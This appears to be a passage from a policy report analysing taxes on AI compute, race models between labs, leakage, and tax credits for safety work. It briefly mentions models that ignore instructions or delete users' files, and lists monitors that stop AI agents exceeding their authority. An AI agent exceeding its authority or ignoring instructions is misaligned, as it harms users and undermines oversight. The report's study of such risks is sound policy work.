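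A and B measure how productive a lab is. Using 1 percent more safety compute raises a lab's safety by α percent, and using 1 percent more performance compute raises its performance by β percent. The last factor in the safety equation is included because a more capable system may be harder to make safe. A 1 percent rise in performance lowers safety by θ percent. A negative θ would mean that better performance makes a system safer.

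A lab's chance of winning is its own performance divided by the total performance of all labs. If one lab has a performance of 3 and its only rival has 1, the first has a 75 percent chance of winning. Safety, s, is the odds that a lab does not cause a disaster, so an s of 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80 percent chance. In the main version of the model, any lab can cause a disaster, and the risks are independent. If two labs both have an s of 4, the chance that neither causes a disaster is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent.

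The winner receives a prize of 1, provided that there is no disaster. In a disaster nobody gets the prize, and each lab bears a cost d. Writing σ for the chance of no disaster, q for the lab's chance of winning and r for the price of compute, its expected payoff is

u = σ × q − (1 − σ) × d − r × (Xs + Xp)

Suppose each of the two labs in the example buys 10 units of compute at a price of 0.01 and would lose 0.5 in a disaster. Each lab's expected share of the prize is 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.32, its expected loss from a disaster is 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.18, and its compute costs 0.10, which leaves a payoff of 0.04. Each lab counts only its own losses, so the model includes the hazard externality. A tax on compute would enter the model as an increase in r.

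Their Claim 1 concerns two identical labs that pay the same price. Raising the price increases the chance of no disaster if and only if θ > α/β. The reason is easiest to see when a lab changes both uses of compute by the same factor, c. Its safety odds are then multiplied by

c^(α − θβ)

With α and β both at 0.5, a 20 percent cut sets c to 0.8. If θ is 1.5, the exponent is −0.25 and the safety odds rise by 5.7 percent, because the lab loses some safety work but gains more from building a less capable and more manageable system. If θ is 0.5, the exponent is +0.25 and the odds fall by 5.4 percent. In the example with odds of 4, this large cut has only a modest effect on the chance of disaster, which goes from 36 percent to 34.6 percent in the first case and to 37.4 percent in the second.

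A sentence in the paper's introduction reverses the condition, linking higher prices to greater safety when safety responds more strongly to safety spending. The version given here matches Claim 1, the equation behind it and the abstract.

Labs in the full model don't have to cut both uses by the same proportion, so Jensen and colleagues solved it by computer. Their program starts with a guess, finds each lab's best response to its rival, and repeats until neither lab wants to change. They could not prove the claims algebraically, but they checked them at many parameter combinations and describe the results as robust observations about the model. Claim 1 also held when they assumed that only the winner could cause a disaster.

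The model leaves out several things that matter for a tax. Compute is its only input, so labs cannot replace chips with staff. Labs choose once, at the same time, and cannot leave the race. The size of the prize does not depend on how good the winning system is.

### What is known about θ

The invented harms in the tax formula imply that θ is 2.5 if α and β are equal. Using 1 percent more capability compute (half a unit) adds 1 to the expected losses of others, while using 1 percent more safety compute (0.05 units) removes 0.4, and θ is the ratio of these two changes. The example therefore assumes that models become much harder to keep safe as their capability grows.

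If θ were 1 instead, a unit of safety would have to prevent harm of 20 to be consistent with the model. A proportional cut would then leave the hazard unchanged, and the best tax rate would fall from 2.0 to 0.9, with the remaining 0.9 due entirely to business stealing. If θ were 0.5, a unit of safety would prevent harm of 40, and the best policy would be a subsidy of 0.9.

Jensen and colleagues do not estimate θ. They cite extensive evidence that performance follows a power law in compute, as in their equations, but little work on safety. A 2022 paper they cite found that models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improved at similar rates as they grew larger. That might suggest α is close to β, but it doesn't show how much harder safety becomes as capability increases. The models in the studies they cite were also far weaker than the ones a tax would cover.

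Jensen and colleagues expect θ to be low, or even negative, when only safe products sell, as with self-driving cars. Some AI safety work fits that description, because customers complain about a model that ignores instructions or deletes their files. They are much less likely to notice that a model would cause a catastrophe in some rare situation. For the risks that this tax addresses, θ seems more likely to be above 1 than below it, but that is a judgement rather than a measurement.

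A tax may pass the test even if θ is lower, because the test also depends on α. If safety responded to compute as it does in Gan's allocation model, where half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, α would be about 0.25 at the example lab's starting split. With β at 0.5, a price increase would then improve safety whenever θ was above 0.5. A compute tax harms safety less when safety depends less on compute, as long as the safety work that uses no chips continues.

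In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, his own summary of the research, McKay Jensen does not consider changing prices alone an especially promising way to improve safety. He thinks taxes or subsidies tied to what labs do, such as a discount for passing a safety audit, would probably work much better.

### Leakage to activities the tax does not reach

Labs can respond to a tax on R&D compute by doing more of an untaxed activity, such as running experiments through a foreign partner. Dávila and Walther (2024), in *Corrective Regulation with Imperfect Instruments*, show how this leakage should change the rate. The authority starts with the harm done by the taxed activity and subtracts the harm done by the untaxed activity, multiplied by how much the untaxed activity grows for each taxed unit removed.

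In the main example, the tax removes ten units of R&D compute and others gain 19. If labs respond by moving two units of capability work to where the tax does not apply, and each unit still does harm of 3, the gain falls to 13 and the best rate falls from 1.9 to 1.3. A move into genuine customer work would matter much less, since customer compute adds little to the hazard directly.

Leakage can also raise the best rate. Dávila and Walther distinguish substitutes, which people use more when the taxed activity shrinks, from complements, which they use less. If labs that train fewer large models also rush fewer releases, the tax reduces an untaxed source of harm. If that adds another 6 to others' gain, the best rate is 2.5.

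The tax also doesn't cover safety effort that uses no chips, and it could raise or lower that effort. A lab with fewer chips might assign its safety researchers to review plans and read logs, which would increase the value of the tax. But researchers who need chips to test their ideas might get less done. If the lab lost staff work worth half a safety unit for every ten units of compute removed, the best rate would fall from 1.9 to 1.5.

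Banking provides some of the best evidence on leakage. Dávila and Walther adapt estimates of how tighter limits on banks' borrowing affect the American mortgage market. Tightening the limits by one percentage point cuts mortgage lending by traditional banks by 5 percent and raises lending by "shadow banks", which are not subject to the rules, by 4 percent. Shadow banks make more than half of these loans, so they replace at least four fifths of the lost lending. Even so, tighter rules are worthwhile unless traditional banks are already severely over-regulated or shadow banks do much more harm.

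If four fifths of the R&D compute that a tax removed also reappeared elsewhere, with the same mix of capability and safety work, the best rate would be about 0.4. If instead half of it moved to less careful developers, and each moved unit did harm of 4, the best rate would be slightly negative. An authority in one country should therefore care a great deal about who picks up the work that its own labs drop. The mortgage figures are not enough to answer that question for AI, because a borrower can switch lenders far more easily than a lab can replace a large cluster of chips.

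An authority could extend the tax to the activities it misses. Dávila and Walther find that this usually yields less than the direct benefit, because some of the activity moves back to what is already taxed. Suppose that half of any cut in domestic compute reappears abroad, and half of any cut abroad reappears at home. An authority that has already adjusted its domestic rate for leakage then gains three quarters of the direct benefit when it begins to tax foreign compute, which is still substantial.

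### Rates that rise with compute

So far the tax rate has been the same for every unit of R&D compute, but an authority that sees how much compute each lab uses in total could charge more for the thousandth unit than for the first. Kang (2024), in *Optimal Indirect Regulation of Externalities*, works out when this helps. He assumes that the authority can see how much of a good each buyer uses, but not how much harm each unit does.

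Suppose two labs each give up one unit of R&D compute whenever the tax rate rises by 1. One causes harm of 1 per unit and the other 3. The best flat rate is 2, which is too high for the first lab and too low for the second. Each error causes a loss of 0.5, so society loses 1 in total compared with charging each lab a rate equal to its harm per unit. If the more harmful lab also uses more compute, the authority can recover that loss by charging 1 per unit up to the smaller lab's level of use and 3 beyond it. If heavy users are no more harmful than light ones, a rising rate gains nothing. Kang describes the gain from a variable rate statistically, as the part of the variation in harm that is explained by the amount of compute used.

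He also shows that the authority can't get the missing information by asking the labs. Two labs that want the same amount of compute will choose the same point on any price schedule, even if they do different amounts of harm, because each will report whatever lowers its bill.

Kang estimated how three taxes would have performed on pollution from Californian cars between 1998 and 2008. The best flat tax on petrol left average losses of $47.9 million a year, a flat tax on miles driven left $38.7 million, and the best variable tax on miles left $34.1 million. Taxing miles instead of petrol saved about twice as much as then varying the rate, though the paper's introduction gives a smaller gain from the variable rate, of $2.5 million a year. The drivers who responded most to price also tended to pollute more per mile, so the best rate fell with mileage for most of them.

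For AI, a rising rate looks more sensible, because a unit of compute at the frontier probably adds more risk than a unit at a lab three years behind. But a lab could split itself into several companies to stay in the lower bands, so the authority would have to add up the compute of affiliated firms. Another drawback is that a rising rate would cost the leader more than its followers and narrow its lead.

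A smaller lead can make a race more dangerous, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Jensen and colleagues tested a related case with two labs, one of which got twice as much performance as the other from the same compute. They halved the price of compute for either the stronger or the weaker lab. With a moderately high θ, the outcome was safest when only the stronger lab got the discount. With a very high θ, it was best to give no discount, but discounting the stronger lab's compute was still better than discounting the weaker lab's. With a low θ, and with either lab able to cause a disaster, it was better to give the discount to the weaker lab. An authority that believes safety gets much harder as capability grows has good reason to tax R&D compute, but also reason to worry about charging the leader more.

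A tax discount for whichever lab seems more careful can also reduce safety. In the same model, the discount helps if only the winner can cause a disaster and the favoured lab considers safety much harder to achieve than its rival does. When the labs' views differ only somewhat, the discount often makes the outcome less safe, because the rival puts less effort into safety to keep up.

### When a limit is better than a rate

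A ceiling on compute can be better than any price schedule without one. In Kang's 2024 model, this happens when, among the buyers who value compute most, the social cost of a unit (supply cost plus harm) rises faster than the value they place on it. Suppose, in arbitrary units, lab A values compute at 10, and each unit costs 5 to supply and does harm of 5. Lab B values it at 12, and each unit also costs 5 to supply but does harm of 9. The ratio of social cost to value is 1.0 for A and 1.17 for B, so ideally B would use less than A. No common price schedule can achieve that, because the lab that values compute more will always choose at least as much as the other. The authority does best by holding both labs to the same amount.

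A ceiling also makes sense when the authority doesn't know which labs do the most harm. In *Prices vs. Quantities*, Kang (2026) considers a regulator that knows the average harm per unit and the range of buyers' demand, but not how the two are related. The regulator chooses the policy that performs best in the worst case, which for a harmful good is a ceiling on quantity, even though it could choose any price schedule. Under a tax, the worst case is that the harm comes from the buyers who want the good enough to pay the tax and keep buying.

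The answer can change if the regulator knows whether the keenest buyers do more or less harm. Kang finds that for goods that benefit others, such as vaccines, a flat subsidy equal to the average benefit is best if the keenest buyers also bring the largest benefits. By the same logic, a flat tax equal to the average harm is best for a harmful good if the keenest buyers do the least harm per unit. Frontier labs are among the keenest buyers of compute and are probably the most dangerous, so the case for a flat tax on all AI developers is weak. It is stronger within a small group of similar labs, where demand is a weaker guide to danger.

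Economists have debated taxes and limits since 1974, when Martin Weitzman compared a fixed tax rate with a fixed quantity. Which works better depends on how steeply the harm and the cost of reducing it change with quantity. If risk jumps once compute passes some level, a flat tax set slightly too low could let labs cross that level, whereas a limit would not. *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* argues that this advantage disappears if the tax rate can vary with quantity to match the harm, or if the authority can adjust the rate after learning that it is wrong. This argument is reasonable for pollution that builds up slowly. With AI, the authority may not know how harm changes with compute, and it may not get a chance to correct the rate after a catastrophe.

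### Keeping the compute tax when audits begin

The authority might later inspect some labs and charge them directly for capability work. Cremer and Gahvari (2002), in *Imperfect observability of emissions and second-best emission and output taxes*, study firms that report their own pollution and face occasional inspections. A firm hides emissions until the expected fine for hiding a little more equals the tax it would save. Inspections cost money, so the best policy leaves firms paying less than the full damage each unit of pollution causes. A tax on the firms' visible output makes up part of the shortfall.

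An R&D compute tax can play the same role, but it still falls on safety work. Suppose the official charge on capability compute is 3, equal to the full harm per unit, but labs hide so much capability compute that they pay only 1 per unit, including expected fines. That leaves an uncorrected harm of 2. With the 9-to-1 response from the main example, the best additional tax on all R&D compute is (2 × 9 − 8) / 10 = 1.0. As audits improve and labs pay more per capability unit, the additional tax should fall, reaching zero when they pay about 2.1. Beyond that point the authority should drop the additional tax, even though labs still pay less than the full harm, because discouraging safety work does more harm than deterring capability work does good.

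## Estimating how much of the race externality the tax corrects

Even the best rate on a proxy can leave most of the harm uncorrected. In the main example above, each rise of 1 in the tax on R&D compute removes nine units of capability compute and one of safety compute, and the best rate is 1.9. To see how much good that rate does, start from no tax at all. The lab then uses 27 more units of capability compute than it would if it paid for the harm. The most valuable of these are worth almost 3 to the lab and the least valuable almost nothing, while each does harm of 3. On average each unit loses society 1.5, so together they lose 40.5. In general:

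loss = ½ × (units given up per rise of 1 in the rate) × (harm per unit − tax per unit)²

Economists call this the deadweight loss. Safety compute has a harm of −8, meaning it benefits others, so with no tax the lab uses eight units too few and society loses 32.

| Policy | Loss from capability compute | Loss from safety compute | Total | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 40.5 | 32.0 | 72.5 | 0% |
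| Tax of 1.9 on all R&D compute | 5.4 | 49.0 | 54.5 | 25% |
| Charge of 3 on capability only | 0 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 56% |
| Charge of 3 and payment of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The tax on all R&D compute removes most of the loss from excess capability work, but it increases the loss from missing safety work by half. If safety made up two of every ten units the lab gave up, the best tax rate would correct only 3 percent of the total loss. If each safety unit prevented harm of 5 instead of 8, the best rate would correct 46 percent. These shares depend on how labs respond to the tax, which nobody has measured.

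### The R² method

*The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies* (Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues, 2020) shows how to estimate, without data on how buyers respond, the share of the possible welfare gain that a tax captures. An analyst estimates the true harm per unit of each product and fits a straight line relating harm to whatever the tax depends on. Under certain conditions, the line gives the best tax for each product, and its R², the fraction of the variation in harm that it explains, equals the share of the gain captured.

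Suppose four AI projects use 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of compute, and the authority can vary the tax per unit with a project's size. In one case, larger projects tend to do more harm per unit. In another, the same four levels of harm per unit are assigned to the projects in a different order.

| Project size | Harm per unit, first case | Best tax by size | Harm per unit, second case | Best tax by size |
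|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.8 | 1 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.2 | 6 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 6 | 5.6 | 3 | 3.8 |

A flat tax of 3.5, the average harm, differs from the four harms by 2.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 2.5, and the squares of these errors add up to 13. In the first case, the best tax by size reduces the total to 3.2, so R² is 1 − 3.2/13, or about 0.75. In the second case, it reduces the total only to 12.8, so R² is under 0.02. The projects are equally dangerous overall in both cases, but only in the first can the authority use size to identify the dangerous ones.

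R² measures the gain over a flat tax equal to the average harm, not the gain over no tax. Suppose each project cuts its compute by one unit for each unit increase in its tax. With no tax, the loss is 31, and the flat tax corrects 79 percent of it. The tax by size corrects 95 percent in the first case. In the second it still corrects 79 percent, even though its R² is close to zero. A low R² means that varying the rate adds little to a flat tax, which may already correct much of the loss.

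A flat tax on R&D compute is therefore the baseline, and its R² is zero by definition. The method can help an authority decide whether to vary the rate, for example by charging more for larger training runs, but it doesn't measure how much a flat tax achieves.

### The conditions behind it

A working paper with the same title by Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2018) sets out the conditions in detail. The market is competitive and has no other failure, and the tax is a formula whose coefficients the authority can choose freely. Three further assumptions matter for AI:

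- The harm per unit of each product stays the same whatever the tax.
- Demand responds in a straight line over the range of taxes under comparison.
- The tax errors (the gaps between the tax on a product and its harm) follow no pattern in demand. Products with large errors are no more or less sensitive to their own price, and products that buyers readily swap for one another do not tend to have similar errors.

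When some products are more sensitive to price than others, the analyst can correct the estimate by giving the more sensitive products more weight in the regression. Substitution between products is harder to correct for. R² understates the share of the gain that the tax captures if close substitutes tend to have similar errors, and overstates it if they tend to be alike in the attribute that sets the tax.

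In a race between labs, the first assumption is the least likely to hold. The harm from a unit of capability compute depends on how fast rivals are moving and how much the industry already knows about safety, and a tax that slowed every lab would change both. Labs also respond to one another, so a lab's reaction to its own tax depends on what its rivals do.

A more basic problem is that the regression needs an estimate of the harm each project does, and nobody has one. Random errors in such estimates lower R², and Jacobsen and colleagues give a correction for that. Errors that are correlated with the taxed variable are more serious. If an authority assumed that a model's danger is proportional to its training compute, and then regressed that danger on compute, it would get an R² of 1 whatever the true relationship was.

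### How proxies for car pollution perform

The method works better for cars, whose harm researchers can estimate. American fuel-economy standards act like a tax on the fuel a car burns per mile. But a car's total carbon emissions also depend on its lifetime mileage, which the standards ignore. Jacobsen and colleagues estimated lifetime mileage from Californian inspection records and a national register of scrapped cars, then regressed models' lifetime emissions on their fuel ratings.

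The R² was 0.29 in their preferred sample and between 0.17 and 0.34 in others, so a policy based on fuel economy captures only about a quarter to a third of the gain from one that also accounts for how long cars last. For cars sold in the 1990 model year, a tax on each model's full lifetime harm would have gained about $3.5 billion over a flat tax, compared with about $0.8 billion for the best tax on fuel use per mile. When the researchers let buyers treat similar cars as closer substitutes, the share stayed between 0.19 and 0.27.

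The loss was much smaller when the policy used a noisy measurement of the right thing. American regulators still use an old laboratory test of fuel economy that is less accurate for some cars than for others. When Jacobsen and colleagues regressed ratings from a newer, more realistic test on the old ones, R² was above 0.97, so an authority that corrected for the old test's average bias would lose very little by using it.

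This suggests that a tax on compute could use rough conversion rates between chips with little harm, as long as the errors were random and labs could not exploit them. Not knowing what the compute is used for is a larger problem, because two labs with the same chip-hours can create very different amounts of danger, much as two cars with the same fuel rating can differ in lifetime emissions.

Petrol taxes have a similar weakness when the aim is to reduce smog, because cars differ widely in how much they pollute per gallon. *The Welfare Impact of Second-Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation* (Knittel and Sandler, 2018) found that the best flat petrol tax removes less than a third of the deadweight loss from this pollution. That share is measured against a baseline of no tax, so it is not comparable with an R².

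*The Welfare Impact of Indirect Pigouvian Taxation* (Knittel and Sandler 2013), an earlier version of the paper, uses about 120 million smog checks in California to estimate that the best flat tax would have removed 30 percent of the loss between 1998 and 2008, and only 25 percent in the second half of that period. The share is low because emissions varied so much between cars. In any given year, the standard deviation was roughly one to three times the mean, so a flat tax would have been far too low for the dirtiest cars and too high for most of the others.

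When all users respond equally to a tax, a simple formula links the spread to the share that a flat tax corrects:

share corrected = 1 / (1 + (standard deviation / mean)²)

A flat tax corrects 80 percent of the loss if the standard deviation of harm per unit is half the mean, 50 percent if the two are equal, and about 31 percent if the standard deviation is one and a half times the mean. Harm per unit varies especially widely under a tax on R&D compute, because the tax also covers safety compute, whose harm is negative. This is why the flat tax corrects only a quarter of the loss in the table at the start of this section.

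Knittel and Sandler also found that drivers of the dirtiest cars responded most to petrol prices. They cut mileage by 2.9 percent when the price rose by 10 percent, while drivers of the cleanest cars barely reacted. This made the best tax about 50 percent higher than the average harm, and the health benefit per gallon saved about 90 percent larger than it would otherwise have been. Labs may well show the reverse pattern, because the most dangerous ones are probably also among the most eager to buy compute.

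Varying the petrol tax by county removed less than 5 extra percentage points of the loss. Taxing cars by type, especially by age, helped most because age is easy to observe and predicts pollution well. The closest equivalent for a lab might be its distance from the frontier, but nobody has tested how much of the variation in danger that explains.

### Gan's model of the race

The car studies take the harm per unit as given. In a race, the harm comes partly from how the labs respond to one another, so estimating it requires a model of the whole race, such as Gan's three-lab model, introduced earlier. That model covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

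Gan calls the monthly rate at which catastrophe strikes the hazard. It has two sources. Running a model of a given capability is dangerous for as long as it continues, and training a stronger model with unknown properties adds danger with each step up in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both:

hazard = (danger of running the current model + danger per step × speed of steps) × e^(−safety knowledge)

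Labs accumulate safety knowledge month by month. At a safety share of 5 percent, a year of learning cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Delay therefore has a benefit and a cost. Labs reach each dangerous level knowing more, but they spend longer at it. Gan calls the net benefit the value of a month, which is the amount by which one more month of delay cuts the total hazard over the takeoff period. At the labs' racing speed, the extra knowledge is worth about 10.8 percent and the extra exposure costs 2.6 percent, leaving 8.3 percent after rounding. (These are percentages of cumulative hazard, where a total of 1 means a 63 percent chance of catastrophe.)

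A lab slows down only if the value of a month is high enough to make up for what it loses. Gan calls the minimum value needed the hurdle, and it differs between three situations.

If a rule sets the same capability share for every lab, a month's delay postpones everyone's profits without changing who wins the prize. At Gan's discount rate, that delay lowers the value of the profits by 0.25 percent, which is the monthly hurdle.

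If labs choose separately but the prize doesn't depend on speed, a lab that slows alone still loses 0.25 percent but cuts the hazard by only a third as much as the three labs would together. The value of a month must therefore be three times as high to justify slowing, which raises the hurdle from 0.25 to 0.75 percent. The increase of 0.50 percentage points is the hazard externality.

Delay costs a lab much more when speed also improves its chance of winning. In Gan's calibration, half the stake of a lab level with its rivals is its expected share of the prize, and the other half is a business it keeps whoever wins. A month's head start raises its chance of winning from 33.3 to about 35 percent, which makes the first half worth 5 percent more and the whole stake worth 2.5 percent more. Adding the 0.25 percent for earlier profits gives a gain of 2.75 percent, and multiplying by three gives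 a hurdle of 8.3 percent. Business stealing accounts for 7.5 percentage points of that hurdle.

Racing labs therefore put 50 percent of their compute into capability, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. The best common rule holds the capability share to 0.06 percent, close to a halt, and cuts the chance of catastrophe to 6 percent. If the rule can delay arrival by at most 12 months, the chance is 47 percent.

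Raising safety spending without limiting speed lowers the risk less. Raising every lab's safety share to 25 percent, as described earlier, leaves the risk at 53.6 percent, closing only about a third of the gap between racing and the common rule. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model it can lower the risk but does not remove the incentive to race.

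### The charge the model implies

Gan does not calculate a tax. The charge below is this report's own arithmetic, based on his hurdles.

At the pace of the common rule, the value of a month is 0.25 percent. A lab that broke away and arrived a month sooner would gain 2.75 percent of its stake, and the extra hazard would cost it a third of 0.25 percent, or 0.08 percent. To remove the temptation, the charge has to equal the difference:

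charge = 2.75 − 0.08 = (8.25 − 0.25) / 3 ≈ 2.7 percent of the lab's stake per month of earlier arrival

The stake is the present value of what the lab expects to own at the end, allowing for the chance of catastrophe. For a stake of $300 billion, the charge would be about $8 billion for each month. A slower target needs a higher charge, because the hazard itself then gives labs less reason to hold back.

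| Length of takeoff the authority aims for | Capability share | Catastrophe risk | Charge per month of arriving early | Share of the risk gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months (racing, no tax) | 50% | 75% | 0 | 0% |
| 30 months (12-month delay) | 7.7% | 47% | about 1.3% | 40% |
| 37 months | 3.1% | 33% | 1.8% | 61% |
| 55 months | 0.33% | 12% | 2.5% | 91% |
| 69 months (common rule) | 0.06% | 6% | 2.7% | 100% |

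Half the full charge closes only 40 percent of the gap. In the 37-month row, labs are charged for all of the hazard they create but not for business stealing. Each lab then stops when the value of a month falls to 2.75 percent, and the risk is 33 percent. In the 55-month row, a charge cancels the reward for getting ahead, but the hazard externality remains. Gan finds that business stealing accounts for 39 to 91 percent of the gap, depending on which externality he removes first, and 65 percent on average. A tax on only the added risk of catastrophe would therefore leave a large part of the race in place.

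A fixed sum per month, based on the stake of a lab level with its rivals, would be too low for a lab that pulled ahead, because a lab's stake grows with its lead. In the model, a lab that paid this sum and arrived 14 months before its rivals would end up about 3 percent better off than if it had stayed level. The percentage should therefore apply to the stake the lab ends up with.

The charge should also stop at the target date. Once a lab has fallen far behind, further delay barely lowers its chance of winning the prize. If each extra month of delay still saved it 2.7 percent of its stake, it would do best to delay forever.

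An authority cannot see arrival dates in advance, so in practice it would have to charge for the compute that brings them forward. Raising the capability share by one percentage point brings arrival forward by about 0.11 months when the share is 50 percent and by about 0.9 months when it is 7.7 percent. A charge per unit of compute that matched the right charge per month of earlier arrival at today's pace would therefore be about eight times too low at the slower pace.

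The model includes only the labs' own losses, but adding the public's losses would barely change the tax rate. A lab never gains more than 2.75 percent of its stake by arriving a month sooner, so any higher charge would stop it from speeding up, however large the public's losses. Including those losses would instead justify a later target date, while including the benefits of earlier AI to consumers, which Gan also leaves out, would justify an earlier one.

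### How far to trust the result

The model's most important limitation for studying a tax is that Gan fixes safety's share of compute at 5 percent, so the share cannot respond to the tax. If labs could choose it, they would move compute from customers to safety, because serving customers earns them nothing in his model. The model therefore cannot show whether a taxed lab would cut safety work that the authority cannot see. It also cannot show whether a higher price for compute makes development safer. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, that depends on how much harder safety becomes as capability grows.

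Gan's equations can still show how much safety work could be lost before a tax stopped reducing risk. Suppose a tax delays arrival by 12 months, but labs accumulate safety knowledge a quarter more slowly. This would happen if they stopped half of the safety work that needs no dedicated compute, since Gan assumes such work provides half of all safety learning. By this report's calculation, the risk would then be about 67 percent, compared with 47 percent if learning had not slowed. If learning slowed by about 35 percent, the risk would be back at 75 percent, its level without the delay.

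In the model, cuts to safety compute alone are unlikely to slow a lab's learning by 35 percent, because the lab would have to cut that compute by about 90 percent. The greater danger is that a lab short of money neglects safety work that doesn't use chips, a change that no tax base that counts chips would reflect.

This problem matters less under a stronger tax. Gan calculated that if safety learning were a quarter slower, the risk under the common rule would rise only from 5.8 to 7.4 percent, because labs moving that slowly have years to learn. At full racing speed, it would rise from 75 to 85.7 percent.

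Gan also assumes that each lab's compute doubles every six months whatever happens. A lab therefore could not reduce a tax on its total compute by slowing down, and the tax would not change how it divided that compute. For the tax to work in the model, it has to fall on capability compute, so the authority needs a way to verify how each lab splits its compute. A tax on all R&D compute would work equally well in the model, but only because labs there cannot cut safety. In reality, a tax would probably also slow the race by leading labs to buy fewer chips, an effect that Gan's numbers do not include.

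Gan assumed that labs race at a 50 percent capability share, then chose how much the prize depends on speed so that the model would reproduce that share. If labs race for some other reason, such as a belief that the danger is much smaller than 75 percent, the strength of the contest in the model is wrong, which makes the charge wrong too.

Gan reran the model with a full-speed risk of 25 percent. The best common rule then cuts the risk to 3.8 percent, so the gap is 21 percentage points instead of 69. The value of a month at racing speed falls to 1.7 percent, and the implied charge to about 0.5 percent of a lab's stake per month. Business stealing accounts for 44 percent of the gap on average, so the hazard externality is the larger part. Labs look easier to slow down in this calculation when the danger is lower, because a weaker contest is enough to explain why they race.

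With a 36-month takeoff and the original 75 percent risk, the implied charge is about 3.4 percent. Plausible changes to two inputs therefore move the charge by a factor of seven. If the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent, or the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes labs choose the 50 percent share, so the method cannot estimate a charge. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates are not conditional on a fast takeoff, so they should be lower than his, but his method still comes close to failing on assumptions that many experts would accept.

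The charge also assumes that the tax covers every lab. In the model, when one lab alone slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut their capability share only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, a reduction 27 percent as large as the one the common rule achieves. An authority with power over one of three leading labs should expect a reduction closer to this than to the one in the last row of the table.

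*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a different model of the race, in which two firms choose when to stop development for good and the danger ends only once both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop within a known length of time. If the news travels slowly enough, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. This suggests that an authority that could quickly confirm that a lab had stopped might reduce the risk without a tax. But faster news also gives each firm a reason to wait for the other to stop first.

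## Giving tax credit for safety work

An authority could tax all R&D compute at the full rate and refund the tax on any compute a lab shows it used for safety work, instead of taxing all R&D compute at one low rate.

### The deposit-refund principle

A tax credit for safety work resembles a bottle deposit. A shopper pays a little extra for every bottle and gets the money back by returning it. Nobody has to catch people littering, because anyone who throws a bottle away has already paid. Economists call this a deposit-refund system, and it suits harmful acts that are easy to hide, as long as people can prove they chose the harmless alternative.

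For the example lab, the deposit is a tax of 3 per unit, the full harm of a capability unit, on all 55 units of R&D compute, or 165 in total. If the lab proves that 5 of the units went to safety work, it gets 15 back and pays 150. A direct charge of 3 on capability compute would raise the same amount from an honest lab, but the authority would have to find the capability work, so a lab would gain from keeping poor logs. The deposit rewards good logs because the lab pays the full tax on any unit without records.

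Labs would need that push. Gan notes that Anthropic says in the registration statement for its stock market listing that it plans and assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". The company's published figure for safety compute relied on best-effort labels.

If claims are honest, refunding the tax on safety work corrects 56 percent of the loss in the example, compared with 25 percent for the best flat tax. This refund leaves safety work untaxed but doesn't reward it. To correct the rest of the loss, the authority would also have to pay the lab for the harm of 8 that each safety unit prevents, which would raise the refund to 11 on a deposit of 3 and lower the example lab's bill to 110. The larger refund also makes lying more profitable, because passing off one capability unit as safety work saves the lab 11 instead of 3.

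*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, suggests that if automated AI research crosses a danger threshold, the government should give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. It also recommends that policy avoid disadvantaging cautious labs and cost little if the danger proves unlikely. A tax credit helps cautious labs because they pay less. But a deposit large enough to slow the race would cost too much if the danger proved unlikely, unless it started only at the threshold.

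### What counts as safety work

Safety work is hard to recognise. Dean and Larsen define capability work to include any experiment to improve algorithms or data, generating and filtering training data, training stronger models, and any internal use of models to help with these. Westover and Sheffield consider a rule that treats everything a company does as capability work, with exceptions that include "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". They allow exceptions so that companies can use their remaining compute to improve safety, and because giving outsiders access to models spreads both power and information about what the models can do.

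Westover and Sheffield want a definition that still works when companies redesign or reframe projects to get around it. They also want reasonable experts to agree on how to label a project, even if the experts disagree about how much it improves capability. They would consider dropping the exception for safety if it proves too hard to judge. That might be acceptable for a limit on capability compute, but it would leave a safety credit with no work to cover. They also treat work that uses little compute as negligible, so a credit based on their definition would not cover much of what makes a lab careful.

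*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes that regulators, when adding up the compute behind a model, leave out activities that a developer undertakes only to reduce risks to society. Dean and Larsen instead classify work by its effect, so work with any benefit to capability counts as capability work whatever its purpose. If a safety team studying deception happens to discover a better way to train models, its project would pass the purpose test but fail the effect test. The purpose test is easy to satisfy and easy to abuse, because a lab can write a statement of purpose before it starts. The effect test is harder to abuse, but a lab may not know whether a project qualifies until the work is finished.

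Some of the most useful safety projects serve both aims:

| Project | How it reduces danger | How it adds capability |
|---|---|---|
| Better automatic graders of a model's answers | They catch harmful or deceptive answers | They give training a more accurate signal |
| Monitors that watch AI agents at work | They stop an agent that exceeds its authority | They let the lab hand more research to agents |
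| Study of a model's internal workings | It may reveal dangerous goals | It may explain why a training run failed |
| Classifiers that block dangerous requests | They prevent misuse | They add little, but let the lab sell stronger models |

Classifiers raise a separate problem, because the compute they need grows with sales. In an example invented by Dean and Larsen, a lab cuts capability work from 66 to 20 percent of its compute. The share used to serve customers rises from 19 to 51 percent, and the share used for classifiers rises from 4 to 11 percent. A credit for classifier compute would partly subsidize serving more customers. That is fairly harmless in itself, but it would use up money meant for research.

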